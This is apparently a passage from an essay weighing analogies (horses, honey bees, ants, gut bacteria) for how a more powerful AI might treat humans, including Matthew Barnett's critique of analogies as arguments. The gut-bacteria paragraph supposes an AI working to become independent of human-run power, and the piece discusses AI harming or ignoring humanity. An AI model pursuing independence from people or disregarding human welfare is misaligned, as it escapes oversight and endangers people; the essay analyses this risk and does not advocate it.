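People paid close attention to horses for thousands of years, but the United States lost most of its horses once tractors replaced them. According to Sherrinford, this happened because horses never traded with their owners. A horse couldn't turn down a job, or save its wages and retire.

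Honey bees have done better than ants. Beekeepers give them hives, sugar syrup and medicine, and take honey and wax. This exchange works without discussion, so Grace may overstate how much communication trade needs. She mentions that farmers have used ants against pests since about the year 400. Still, the beekeeper sets the terms, and may kill and replace a queen who lays too few eggs. The arrangement also does nothing for the thousands of wild bee species that make no honey for people.

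Gut bacteria are a good example of how something can be safe without people paying attention to it. Everyone feeds trillions of them, though for most of history nobody knew they existed. They are fairly safe because they help digest food and the body does badly without them, but an antibiotic taken for a sore throat can still kill great numbers of them by accident. An AI that runs on electricity from human power stations now depends on people in a similar way, but it can work on becoming independent, whereas people have made little effort to live without gut bacteria.

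### What an analogy can establish

In *Against most AI risk analogies* (2024), Matthew Barnett accepts that analogies can help explain an idea to newcomers. But he objects that people keep mistaking them for arguments, and that writers often mean them as arguments.

An analogy can refute a claim that something never happens. One flooded anthill shows that a powerful creature can harm what it doesn't hate. Powerful creatures also don't always wipe out what they ignore, since there are 20 quadrillion ants. Hawking and Schmidhuber therefore each have a sound reply to an opponent who makes the absolute claim.

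Neither reply shows how likely an AI is to do the same. To estimate that, we would need many cases in which one kind of mind had far surpassed another, and some idea of how often the weaker one survived. The examples of ants, horses, bees and bacteria all involve the same powerful species, humans, and our treatment of them reflects human traits, such as needing to breathe, getting bored, liking honey and sometimes being sentimental about horses. More examples of this kind would teach us more about people, but not much about what an AI would want, what it would need from us or what it would lose by leaving us alone.
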